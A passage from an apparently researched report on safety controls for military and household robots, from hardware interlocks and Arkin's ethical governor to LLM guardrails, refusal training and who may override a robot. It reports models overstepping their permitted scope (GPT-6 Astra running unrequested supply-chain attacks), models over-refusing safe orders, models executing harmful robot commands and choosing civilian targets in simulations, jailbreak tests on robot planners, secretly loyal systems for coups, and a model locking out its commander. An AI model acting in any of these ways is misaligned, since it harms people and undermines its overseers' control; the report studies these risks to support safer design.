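Other devices check whether the weapon is where its designers expected it to be. Crawford (2023) describes one added to the W-25 warhead so that it could fire only under conditions that matched its intended use. Such sensors may detect a period of free fall or a certain pattern of acceleration, in the right order. They are a good model for the junction because they measure physical facts that a neural network's errors can't change. A sensor on a rifle could likewise allow it to fire only when it is in contact with its mount.

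Separate storage would also work well for robots, since a soldier could keep the rifle's bolt until the unit needed the robot to shoot. Making a sentry lock after a few wrong codes is riskier, because an enemy could send wrong codes to disable it just before an attack.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails in other ways. They are scarce and guarded, so a robot won't come across an unlocked one. A nuclear force can also wait longer for codes than a sentry under fire can. Even for nuclear weapons, the Department of Defense describes its measures as ways to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, and an enemy who captures a robot may have months to work on it.

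Unlike a nuclear weapon, a general-purpose robot might tamper with its own locks, because it has hands and may be able to use tools. Its interlocks therefore need to sit where it can't reach them, with a tamper switch that cuts the firing circuit if anything opens the cover.

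## Software that checks each action before it happens

A safety filter checks each proposed action. Unlike an interlock, which works the same way whoever is in front of the rifle, it can stop one shot and allow the next, but only if it has accurate information about both.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known filter for weapons is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues developed between 2007 and 2009 with US Army funding. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It has four inputs: the proposed action, sensor data (including how certain the software is about each target), intelligence from military networks, and a set of constraints.

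Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation, and has a plain-language description and a logical formula. One prohibition applies when the software has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Constraints from the law of war are stored in long-term memory, and changing them requires special permission with two keys. The rules of engagement for a single mission are stored in short-term memory.

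The governor checks a proposed attack in this order:

1. Someone must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need for the attack.
2. The software's certainty about the target must be above a threshold that people set before the mission. If it is too low, the robot can try to get a better view.
3. No prohibition may apply.
4. At least one obligation must require the attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". Otherwise, the robot holds fire.
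5. The governor searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least harm, then compares that harm with the target's importance on a scale from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a target rated 1 justified no collateral damage and a target rated 5 justified a high level of it.

The governor either permits an attack, perhaps with a different weapon or aim, or blocks it. If it blocks the attack, it reports the reason to the operator and the planning software.

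Arkin's team tested the prototype on a simulated drone with four missiles and two 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, enemy soldiers attended a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where the drone could attack. The main software ordered an attack, and the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other scenario, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, and it let the drone drop a bomb that might kill the people in the taxi.

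These scenarios show that the logic works when its inputs are correct. The simulated drone had already identified its targets, and the weapon effects and the proportionality table were hypothetical. Arkin's team called accurate target identification in war a major assumption.

Critics answer that the governor inherits every error of perception. Suppose the software labels a farmer as a fighter with 95% certainty, the threshold is 90%, and there is no landmark nearby. The farmer then passes the same checks as a real fighter. A higher threshold helps only if the certainty figures are reliable. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, describe the uncertainty estimates of current vision-language-action models as poorly calibrated. A model that is "95% certain" may therefore be wrong far more often than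 one time in 20.

The last check is whether the attack is proportionate, and Nallur concluded in 2020 that no known governor could work this out. Arkin's table greatly reduces the need for that judgement by using a rating of the target's importance, but the rating may be out of date by the time the robot attacks.

### The claim about soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself, and it feels no fear or anger. It could have better sensors than a person and combine more information before firing. It could also avoid the human tendency to distort new information to fit expectations, which Arkin believes contributed to the Vincennes disaster. It could report violations by the soldiers around it.

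His main evidence about soldiers is a survey of American troops in Iraq, published by the US Army Surgeon General's office in 2006. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property when it wasn't necessary. Seventeen per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as those with low levels to say they had mistreated non-combatants.

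The survey is good evidence that soldiers often fall short, but not that a robot would do better, because it mostly concerns deliberate misconduct. A robot without anger might well commit less misconduct and still kill more people by mistaking them for fighters. Arkin accepts that telling fighters from non-combatants is one of several "daunting problems" still to solve.

Some of his other evidence points the other way. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, only 15% of whom had fired at enemy positions during an engagement. Historians have disputed such figures, but if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, that reluctance probably protects some civilians too. A robot would have no such reluctance unless its designers found a way to build it in.

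### Handing control to a simpler program

Runtime assurance deals with a narrower problem than Arkin's. An army may want a neural network to drive a truck, even though nobody can prove how the network will behave in every situation. Engineers therefore add a simple backup controller whose behaviour they can prove, and a monitor that decides which of the two controls the truck.

The switching rule runs many times a second:

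1. The monitor reads the truck's position and speed.
2. It predicts where the truck will be, and how fast it will be moving, if it follows the network's next command.
3. It checks whether the backup controller could still keep the truck safe from there, under the worst conditions the engineers have allowed for.
4. If it could, the network's command goes through. If not, the backup takes over immediately.

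The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still succeed, which is usually well before anything has visibly gone wrong. It should return control to the network only once the truck is well clear of the limit. Otherwise control might keep switching back and forth between the two.

A similar system has flown on American F-16 fighters since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path, and if the pilot is almost out of time to avoid the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. It protects against a pilot's mistakes rather than a neural network's, but the switching rule is much the same.

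Runtime assurance works only if there is a safe action to switch to. A truck can usually brake to a stop. A two-legged robot that freezes in mid-stride will fall over, so its backup controller has to be able to finish the step. A robot cannot take back a rifle shot, so the monitor has to act before the robot fires.

### Braking before the line

A barrier function can intervene more gently, by adjusting a command instead of replacing the whole controller. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the machine's state $x$ that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The filter keeps $h(x)$ at or above zero while changing the proposed command as little as possible:

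$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \geq -\alpha\, h(x).$$

Here $u$ is the command the machine will carry out, and $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. The engineers choose the positive number $\alpha$, which determines how early the filter starts to limit the machine's commands. The condition allows $h$ to fall quickly when the limit is far away, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all once $h$ reaches zero.

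Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a geofence at 10 metres a second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate:

$$\frac{10^2}{2 \times 4} = 12.5 \text{ metres}.$$

At this speed, $h$ is therefore the distance to the line minus 12.5 metres. The stopping distance shrinks as the vehicle slows, so the filter keeps recalculating it. With $\alpha$ set to 1 per second, the condition limits the vehicle's acceleration to $4(h/10 - 1)$. In every row of the table, the vehicle is still travelling at 10 metres a second and the network's command is to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared.

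| Distance to the line | $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5 m | 20 m | +4 | Passes the request unchanged |
| 22.5 m | 10 m | 0 | Holds the current speed |
| 17.5 m | 5 m | −2 | Brakes at half strength |
| 12.5 m | 0 m | −4 | Brakes fully |

If the filter has the correct position and braking rate, the vehicle provably stays behind the line. But suppose the navigation system places the vehicle 15 metres further back than it really is. When the filter calculates that 12.5 metres are left, the vehicle is already 2.5 metres past the line. It brakes fully and stops 15 metres past the line. The calculated value of $h$ never drops below zero, so the vehicle's log would record no violation.

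Engineers can protect against such an error by subtracting another 15 metres from $h$. The vehicle then stops 15 metres short of the line when its position is right, and 30 metres short when the error goes the other way. This margin covers ordinary navigation errors but would do little against a false satellite signal that shifts the position by 500 metres. The assumed braking rate can also be wrong. If mud halves it, the vehicle needs 25 metres to stop, and a filter that starts braking with only 12.5 metres left will let it run 12.5 metres too far.

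### Shields built from temporal logic

Barrier functions suit quantities that change smoothly, such as distance and speed. For rules about events and deadlines, engineers can build a shield, a filter derived from rules in temporal logic. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, explain that roboticists add such layers because a controller that works well on average can still act dangerously in rare situations.

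Take the junction's ambulance rule, which gives the robot 60 seconds to open the road. Suppose the robot walks at 5 km/h, and it needs 40 seconds to climb into the truck and move it. Engineers would build the shield before the shift:

1. They list the possible situations, including where the robot and the truck are and how long an ambulance has been waiting.
2. A program marks every situation in which the rule is already broken.
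3. It then marks the situations in which the robot could no longer be sure of keeping the rule. If the robot is 40 metres from the truck when an ambulance arrives, for example, it needs 29 seconds to walk back and another 40 to clear the road, which is nine seconds too many.
4. It repeats the third step until it finds nothing more to mark.

During the shift, the shield blocks any action that would lead to a marked situation. The robot therefore can't walk more than about 28 metres from the truck while the truck is blocking the road, even if no ambulance is in sight. The program calculated this limit from the deadline, and a person writing rules by hand could easily have missed it.

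The list of situations doubles with each yes-or-no fact added, so thirty facts give more than a billion combinations. Engineers keep the list short by leaving things out, and the shield doesn't protect against whatever they omit, such as a truck that won't start. It also can't resolve the conflict between the ambulance rule and the closure rule, so someone has to rank those rules beforehand.

### Guardrails for robots run by language models

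A robot that takes orders in ordinary language may receive one that no engineer anticipated. Some newer guardrails therefore use a language model to identify the dangers in each case and fixed logic to enforce the result. Unlike a refusal trained into the robot's own model, this check still applies when that model fails to refuse.

RoboGuard, which Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues published in 2025, starts with general safety rules that people write. A separate language model, which doesn't receive the user's order, applies those rules to the robot's map of its surroundings. "Don't block emergency exits" might become a ban on parking at one door. The model writes these specific rules in temporal logic, and another program changes the robot's plan to comply with them while keeping as much of the plan as it can.

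Ravichandran's team attacked the system with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model ignore its training. In simulation and on a real robot, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from over 90% to under 2.5%. This improvement applies to dangers that the written rules cover.

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, present a system called SafeGate that looks for dangers without relying on a fixed set of rules to find them. It works in six stages:

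1. A language model looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards in the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. It also lists important facts that it doesn't know.
2. The system matches each hazard to a template, written by people, that says how to prevent it.
3. Fixed rules decide whether to authorise the order, reject it or ask a person. The system rejects an order with a severe hazard that it can't prevent, and asks about a hazard that has no template.
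4. For an authorised order, it combines the templates into a "contract" of conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before certain actions, and conditions that trigger a halt.
5. It checks the robot's plan against the contract.
6. It checks the conditions again before and after each action, and halts the robot if one fails.

Obi and colleagues compared the first three stages with two rule-based systems, RoboGuard and SELP, and with two general language models prompted to make the same decision. The benchmark had 230 written orders for household and assistance robots, of which 83 were safe and 100 were unsafe. For most of the other 47, the right response was to ask for more information.

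| System | Safe orders accepted | Unsafe orders accepted | Ambiguous orders it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 93% | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 0% | 72% |
| SELP | 86% | 26% | Can't ask |
| RoboGuard | 75% | 39% | Can't ask |

SafeGate did best on the clear cases, although its small lead over SELP on safe orders could be due to chance. It did much worse on the ambiguous ones, asking for more information only 28% of the time. Obi and colleagues say it could resolve many of the rest by reasoning, but they had labelled these orders as needing a question.

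If a system makes no mistakes on 100 unsafe orders, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, even if the orders are typical of those it will receive in use. An enemy would also look for the orders most likely to get through.

RoboGuard's 39% is consistent with its earlier result of under 2.5%. The earlier test used jailbreaks to try to cause harms that RoboGuard's rules covered, while many of the new orders were dangerous because of missing information or later consequences. For example, "Bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" breaks no obvious rule, but nobody has said what is in the bottle. Obi and colleagues wrote the benchmark and ran their competitors' systems, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

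Obi and colleagues then tried 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home. SafeGate blocked all 30, and RoboGuard authorised 28. Because SafeGate never let a task start, this experiment didn't test whether its monitor could stop a robot halfway through one. They also tried the monitor on a real robot, but describe the results only in general terms, without a failure rate.

The benchmark orders came with a written description of the scene, so this test didn't measure what happens when a camera misses a person. Neither RoboGuard nor SafeGate was tested on an armed robot or a battlefield. As designed, SafeGate should reject every order to fire at a person, because shooting someone is a severe hazard that the robot can't prevent while carrying out the order. Its rules would need major changes for combat. It might be more useful for orders involving the truck, the doors and the ammunition boxes.

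### What a guarantee covers

All of these filters guarantee that the robot will stay within the limit, provided that the measurements are right and the real machine behaves like the engineers' model of it. The strength of the guarantee depends on how the robot obtains the facts it needs.

The filter's most reliable information is about the robot's own body. A sensor in each joint measures its angle directly, so the filter can keep an arm from bending too far or a rifle barrel from rising above a set angle. Speed measurements are nearly as reliable, although wheels can slip. Distance to a geofence is less certain, because an enemy can fake the satellite signal. Checking for a person in the line of fire requires a detector, which may miss people in fog. Judging whether that person is surrendering requires interpreting the scene, and no proof about the filter can ensure that the interpretation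 is correct.

Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot handing someone a knife. A filter for physical limits can keep the robot's arm from hitting the person, but can't detect that this handover is dangerous. A language model may be able to detect the danger, but it is too slow to prevent a collision. They recommend using both, with a "decision gate" that checks plans and an "action gate" that checks each movement. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for guardrails in general, which tend to cover a lot of behaviour weakly or a little of it strongly.

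At the junction, a fast filter could reliably keep the truck below a set speed. A slower check could assess, with much less certainty, whether the truck should move at all. Using both would be sensible, but the strong guarantee about speed shouldn't make anyone more confident in the judgement about whether to move.

A guardrail can also make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Kim and colleagues warn that models from different companies may share training data, which could give them some of the same blind spots. If neither model was trained on many examples of wounded people crawling, both may classify a crawling man as an attacker, and the guardrail's approval would add very little evidence that he is one.

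### Delay and needless blocking

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that when a robot has only milliseconds to react, even a short delay for a safety check can make the right decision useless. Suppose a language model takes two seconds to judge whether the road ahead is safe. A vehicle moving at 10 metres a second covers 20 metres in that time and needs another 12.5 metres to brake, so it has to start the check at least 32.5 metres before the danger. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead, the vehicle can stop in time only if a faster filter reacts almost immediately.

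The fast filter could slow the robot while the language model finishes its check. Kim and colleagues propose something similar, but this also slows the robot when there is no danger. The language model's approval can also go out of date. A road that was empty when the check began may have a family on it two seconds later, so the robot needs to check again just before any action it can't undo.

Filters can also block too many safe orders. In the SafeGate benchmark, GPT-4o accepted only about half of the safe orders, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about one in eight. Both are old models by late 2026, and newer ones may do better. But a robot that refused half its legitimate orders would be of little use in a firefight, and its unit would soon look for a way to turn the filter off.

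Adding filters can make this worse. Three filters that each wrongly block 10% of acceptable actions will together block about 27% of them if their mistakes are independent. Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household robot that is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A strict rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand. They suggest the decision gate should let the robot continue if the action gate can keep the pan a metre from the child instead of the usual 30 centimetres. It's a good idea, but they offer it as an example and don't report testing it.

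How strict the filter should be also depends on the action. Wrongly stopping the robot from lifting a box means someone has to lift it by hand, whereas wrongly allowing a shot may kill someone. It makes sense to use a much stricter setting for the rifle than for the boxes, even though this may sometimes prevent the robot from defending its own side.

### Who may override the filter

Any filter will sometimes be wrong, so an army has to decide who can overrule it. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion to the governor, the responsibility advisor, which manages these overrides. According to the technology writer Paul Hyman, one person can press a "don't shoot" button, but two people must sign off before the robot takes a shot the governor has blocked. Military lawyers then receive a message so that they can review the decision.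 Arkin hoped this review would discourage illegal attacks.

Making it easier to stop a shot than to force one is sensible, because a commander can usually reconsider a shot the robot didn't take. This works less well for the truck, because standing still can be dangerous. SafeGate's monitor, for example, rejects every further action once it has halted the robot. If a false alarm triggered it at the junction, the truck could stay across the road with an ambulance waiting behind it. The unit should therefore let any member stop the rifle or open the road, but still require two people to approve a shot the filter has blocked.

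The robot's own model should never be able to override the filter. If it could do so with a good enough argument, it might give itself permission to fire, and an enemy could try to supply the argument. If the radio is down, nobody else can override the filter either, so a blocked shot has to stay blocked even if the refusal was a mistake.

Frequent false alarms would weaken the two-person rule. If the filter blocks 99 lawful shots for every unlawful one, the two people will get used to approving blocked shots and may well approve the unlawful one without looking closely.

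## Training the model to refuse, and deciding whose orders it follows

A safety filter checks a model from outside. Developers can also train the model itself to make it less likely to propose harmful acts. Training can cover situations that nobody wrote a filter for. But once a robot can refuse an order that seems wrong, an army has to decide who prevails when the robot and its commander disagree.

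### How developers train in a limit

The simplest way to train a robot to refuse is to add examples of refusal to its training data. A robot that has learned only from completed tasks tends to complete whatever it is told to do. In *HazardArena* (2026), researchers trained a robot arm on safe household tasks, then gave it unsafe instructions that needed similar movements. The arm completed 39.6% of the unsafe instructions. After the researchers added refusals to the training, it completed 0.4%, or about two in 500 trials. Its success rate on safe instructions barely changed, from 46.0% to 47.4%.

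The arm failed at more than half of its safe tasks, so lack of skill probably also kept it from completing some of the unsafe instructions. But lack of skill can't explain a fall from 39.6% to 0.4%, because the arm was just as good at the safe tasks as before. The trials covered only five families of household task, so they don't show how the arm would handle an unfamiliar danger.

Developers can also train a model on written principles. In constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, a language model drafts an answer, criticises it against a list of principles and rewrites it. Developers then train the model to prefer the better version, without a person having to judge every answer.

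A third method is to penalise unsafe actions. The model tries many actions, and training makes the ones with high scores more likely. In its simplest form, the score is

$$\text{score} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \text{harm},$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. This puts a price on harm but doesn't forbid it. Suppose a robot truck gains one point by cutting through a courtyard and loses 50 points if it hits someone. If it hits someone once in 100 trips, the average loss is half a point, so training favours the short cut. A penalty of 1,000 points would reverse that, but the truck might then learn to avoid driving near people at all, even when its job requires it.

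### Google DeepMind's robot constitutions

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a way to use written principles without retraining the model. They put a "constitution", a list of rules which people can read and edit, into the text that the model reads before it judges an instruction.

They compared 339 constitutions on a benchmark called ASIMOV (unrelated to DARPA's programme of the same name). Many of the benchmark's questions come from hospital injury reports or from pictures of homes and offices that an image generator had made more dangerous. The model has to judge whether an instruction is undesirable, which can depend on the robot's job. For example, picking up a chainsaw to cut off a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler.

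The researchers measured how often the model agreed with people. In an adversarial test, they also told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution. Random answers would be right about half the time.

| Constitution | Agreement with people | Agreement in the adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
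| 128 rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Written rules helped a well-behaved model only slightly, and part of that gain may come from the wording of the question, which was vaguer when the model had no rules. The rules helped much more when the model's values were reversed. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules hold up better because they need less moral judgement. For example, bad values change what a model takes "do what a good person would do" to mean, but not what it takes "stay inside the fence" to mean.

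The most robust constitution is about 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel. A robot would take longer to process it before each decision than a shorter one, and few officers would read it closely. Automatic amendment can make a rule more general, but in some cases it also lowered agreement. After ten rounds of amendment, agreement under Asimov's Three Laws fell from 85.1% to 81.5%, and from 65.1% to 54.0% in the adversarial test.

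Models can also apply rules too literally. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. A robot with a rule against damaging medical supplies might likewise refuse to open a box of bandages.

### Later versions of ASIMOV

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the ASIMOV benchmark. The best models at the time could name the most likely injury in a written scenario in about 92% of cases, but the top score for predicting whether a particular action would make the injury more or less likely was 74%. Most models also did worse on video than on text.

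One part of the benchmark gives a model a rule about the robot's body, such as a 20-kilogram lifting limit, and asks it to point to the objects in a picture that the robot may handle. The models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Knowing that heavy objects are dangerous is evidently easier than working out which object in a picture is too heavy for a particular robot.

In another part, models must identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented an accident shown in a video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by an average of about 0.75 seconds, long enough for a truck moving at 10 metres a second to travel 7.5 metres.

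Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 examples that showed it how to list the objects in a picture, mark each one as allowed or forbidden, and only then answer. A further round of training penalised the model for pointing at anything forbidden. The trained model broke fewer rules than any of the major models they compared it with, and pointed about as accurately. The result is encouraging for so few examples, but the training and test pictures came from the same process, and the model only had to point at objects, which is much easier than lifting them.

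The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests models that direct other models. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says it measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. *ARC* points out that passing such a test doesn't establish what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site. The test also doesn't measure timing, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists end-to-end timing on real robots among the gaps in current benchmarks.

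Google DeepMind's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the company's latest planning model stops a humanoid when someone comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. That would be useful in a warehouse, but anyone could stop a sentry robot that behaved this way by walking up to it. The model's official description, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), forbids using it for safety-critical work. Training a model to avoid household injuries gives its developer no reason to think the model will obey the law of war.

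### Refusing in text, obeying as a robot

A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may carry out the same request when it controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested this with RoboHarm, a set of harmful instructions for a two-armed robot. It gave the same models each task both as a text request and as an order to a robot, with little or no attempt to trick them. Two models refused 76% and 100% of the text requests, but neither refused any order in 201 trials on the real robot.

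*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, refused only two of 100 harmful instructions in RoboHarm and completed 60, including 17 of 20 attempts to stab a baby doll. In the other 38 trials it didn't refuse but failed to finish the task, so its failures prevented far more harm than its refusals.

The control software may explain much of this. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* examined a widely used program that prompts the model for one movement at a time towards the user's goal. The program never prompts the model to consider whether the robot should pursue that goal, so the model lacks the obvious opportunity to refuse that it has in a conversation.

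Some robot models can't refuse even in principle. The vision-language-action models in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) output only actions, so any spoken or written refusal has to come from another model. An army that buys such a robot because its language model behaved well in conversation would therefore not have tested the model that chooses the robot's actions.

### Language models choosing targets

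In *Red Lines and Grey Zones*, Drinkall tested how language models choose military targets. In each simulation, a single model ran all six imaginary countries in an air conflict. On each of 14 turns, a country could choose up to three of 30 actions, from diplomacy to air strikes. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulations, split between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

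The benchmark counts strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations. It also assigns each type of target a typical civilian death toll, based on three historical attacks. A strike on a bridge scores 5, and a strike on a residential area scores 221.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
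|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so even Llama's civilian strikes were a small share of its choices. A model that almost always chooses a lawful action can still commit a war crime in most simulated wars if it makes enough choices. The average toll of the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a short test would have missed much of the increase.

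Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The study has no human players for comparison, and all three models are old by late 2026. The results suggest that general-purpose models can choose unlawful targets without anyone asking them to, and that the choice of model matters, but they don't show how often this would happen in a real war.

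### Why a trained limit is weaker than a fixed one

Training makes a robot more likely to refuse an unlawful order, but can't guarantee that it will. If a fleet failed to refuse 0.4% of unlawful orders, it would obey about four in every 1,000. An interlock can also fail, but rewording an order doesn't make that more likely.

One weakness of refusal training is unfamiliar situations, such as when someone surrenders without raising their hands. Developers can add that case to the training, but they can't list every way someone might surrender.

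An attacker may also manipulate the robot's instructions by rewording an order or describing it as part of a drill. A lie about the facts is even harder to resist. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot told to deliver a cake that is really a bomb. If the robot cannot independently check the package, no list of principles will help it, because there is nothing wrong with delivering a cake.

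Later training can also unintentionally weaken a limit. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* reports that a simple test of the internal numbers of ordinary language and vision models could separate harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. After robot training, much of that separation disappeared, especially when the harm was only implied. This doesn't prove that every robot model becomes more dangerous, but an army should retest its robots' refusals after teaching them a new task.

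An army with full access to a model can also remove the refusals on purpose. Trained limits are therefore most useful against accidents, careless orders and low-ranking abusers, and much less useful against whoever controls the training.

### When a model does more than it was asked

RoboHarm shows models obeying when they should refuse. Software tests in 2026 found the opposite problem, in which models exceeded their orders.

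In September, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, tampering with software that its real target relied on. Nobody had requested these attacks, and the targets were outside the model's permitted scope. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

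The same month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These results don't mean that an armed robot would exceed its orders 29% of the time. The institute ran its test entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. A model can try thousands of things on a computer network in the time it takes a robot to cross a road. Many robot models also don't plan, and only choose the next movement.

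The results matter most for the planning model at the top of a system such as Fury. A planner told to keep the junction closed could decide to seize a tractor or redirect a drone to help do so. The tests show that a capable model can take such steps in pursuit of a goal, and that a newer model can be worse than its predecessor. An army therefore shouldn't assume that better models will stay within their orders without other limits. The same model can also both exceed its orders and fail to refuse harmful ones, since GPT-6 Astra refused almost nothing in RoboHarm.

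### The case for refusing unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when the person in charge orders otherwise. They contrast such agents with an "AI henchman", which would break the law out of loyalty to its user and would not be restrained by fear of prison, as a human accomplice may be. They are particularly worried about governments, because officials who refuse unlawful orders help protect the public from the state.

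Soldiers already have a duty to refuse some orders. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, treats any order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so a soldier who carries one out can't use the order as a defence. Each soldier in a platoon ordered to shoot its prisoners has a reason to refuse, whereas a commander with an obedient robot could have the prisoners shot without anyone else's agreement.

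Most unlawful orders are harder to recognize than "Shoot the prisoners," which is unlawful in almost any circumstances. Whether "Fire on that house" is lawful depends on who is inside and what the attack would achieve, and a robot may know neither.

A robot that tried to judge every order would also refuse many lawful ones. Suppose ten of every 10,000 orders are unlawful, and the robot refuses nine of them but also 1% of the lawful orders. About 100 of its roughly 109 refusals would be mistakes, and officers would soon stop taking them seriously. It makes more sense to train the robot to refuse a short list of flagrant crimes, such as killing prisoners, and leave doubtful cases to people.

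### Coups without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) raises the concern that robots could help someone seize power in their own country. Seizing power by force has traditionally required many people's help, and any of them might refuse, delay or warn others. If robots can do the soldiers' work, the plotters need only the few people who control the robots.

South Korea came close to testing this check in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got in and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later partly credited this to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively, which a robot designed to follow orders efficiently would not have done.

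Davidson and colleagues describe two ways in which machines could become loyal to the wrong people. A head of state could openly order systems that obey only him. Or someone who helps build a system could secretly train it to serve them, and it might behave normally until they needed it. The second is harder to guard against because a test would have to find the one situation that reveals the hidden loyalty.

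Human soldiers don't always refuse, though. They have carried out many coups, often on their own generals' initiative. Robots that obeyed only a lawful civilian government could make such coups harder. No government could replace its army with today's humanoids, but the danger of losing human refusal would grow as robots made up more of a country's force.

Training robots to refuse to take part in a coup would help, but a robot may not be able to tell who the lawful commander is. A president may say that martial law is constitutional while parliament says it isn't. A signed command proves who sent it, but not whether that person had the authority to give it. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments should buy such systems from several suppliers. These measures seem more dependable because they don't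 require a robot to settle a constitutional dispute.

### The worry about a weapon that judges orders

The opposing worry is that a weapon that decides which orders to follow is itself out of control. If it wrongly refuses to defend the junction, soldiers may die. An enemy who learns what triggers a refusal could stage it, for example by pretending to surrender before an attack. Whoever trains the robot, though unelected, also gains a kind of veto over the army.

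The most serious version of this objection is that a robot might do more than refuse. A model that concludes its commander is about to commit a crime could try to prevent it, perhaps by locking him out of the system or ordering other robots to stop him. That would be mutiny, even if the model were right. The tests of GPT-6 Astra make it harder to dismiss the possibility of a model taking drastic steps nobody requested.

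An army can reduce this risk by allowing the robot to refuse an order but not to resist the people giving it. The robot could decline to fire, report why and do nothing else about the order. People could still switch it off, and two of them could overrule a mistaken refusal. A soldier could also do the job himself with a rifle, so a refusal wouldn't leave the unit defenceless as long as it still had soldiers.

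This arrangement is weaker against a coup, because the plotters may include the people who can overrule the robot. For domestic operations, a state could require one of the two approvals to come from someone outside the military chain of command, such as a judge. That would slow the response to a real attack, and a judge can be threatened or replaced, but the plotters would at least need the cooperation of someone they didn't command.

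The right balance also depends on the weapon. A ship's gun has seconds to stop a missile and little opportunity to commit an atrocity, so there is a strong case for having it simply fire when its conditions are met. A robot that can guard prisoners, search houses and surround a parliament has far more opportunities to carry out an unlawful order, so some mistaken refusals are worth accepting.

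## Human supervision and lost communications

A robot that reaches the limit of its permissions, or refuses an order, often has to ask a person what to do next. That person may be watching a dozen robots over a bad radio link. An army therefore has to decide how much to leave to its supervisors, and what a robot should do when none of them can answer.

### Approving, watching and setting limits

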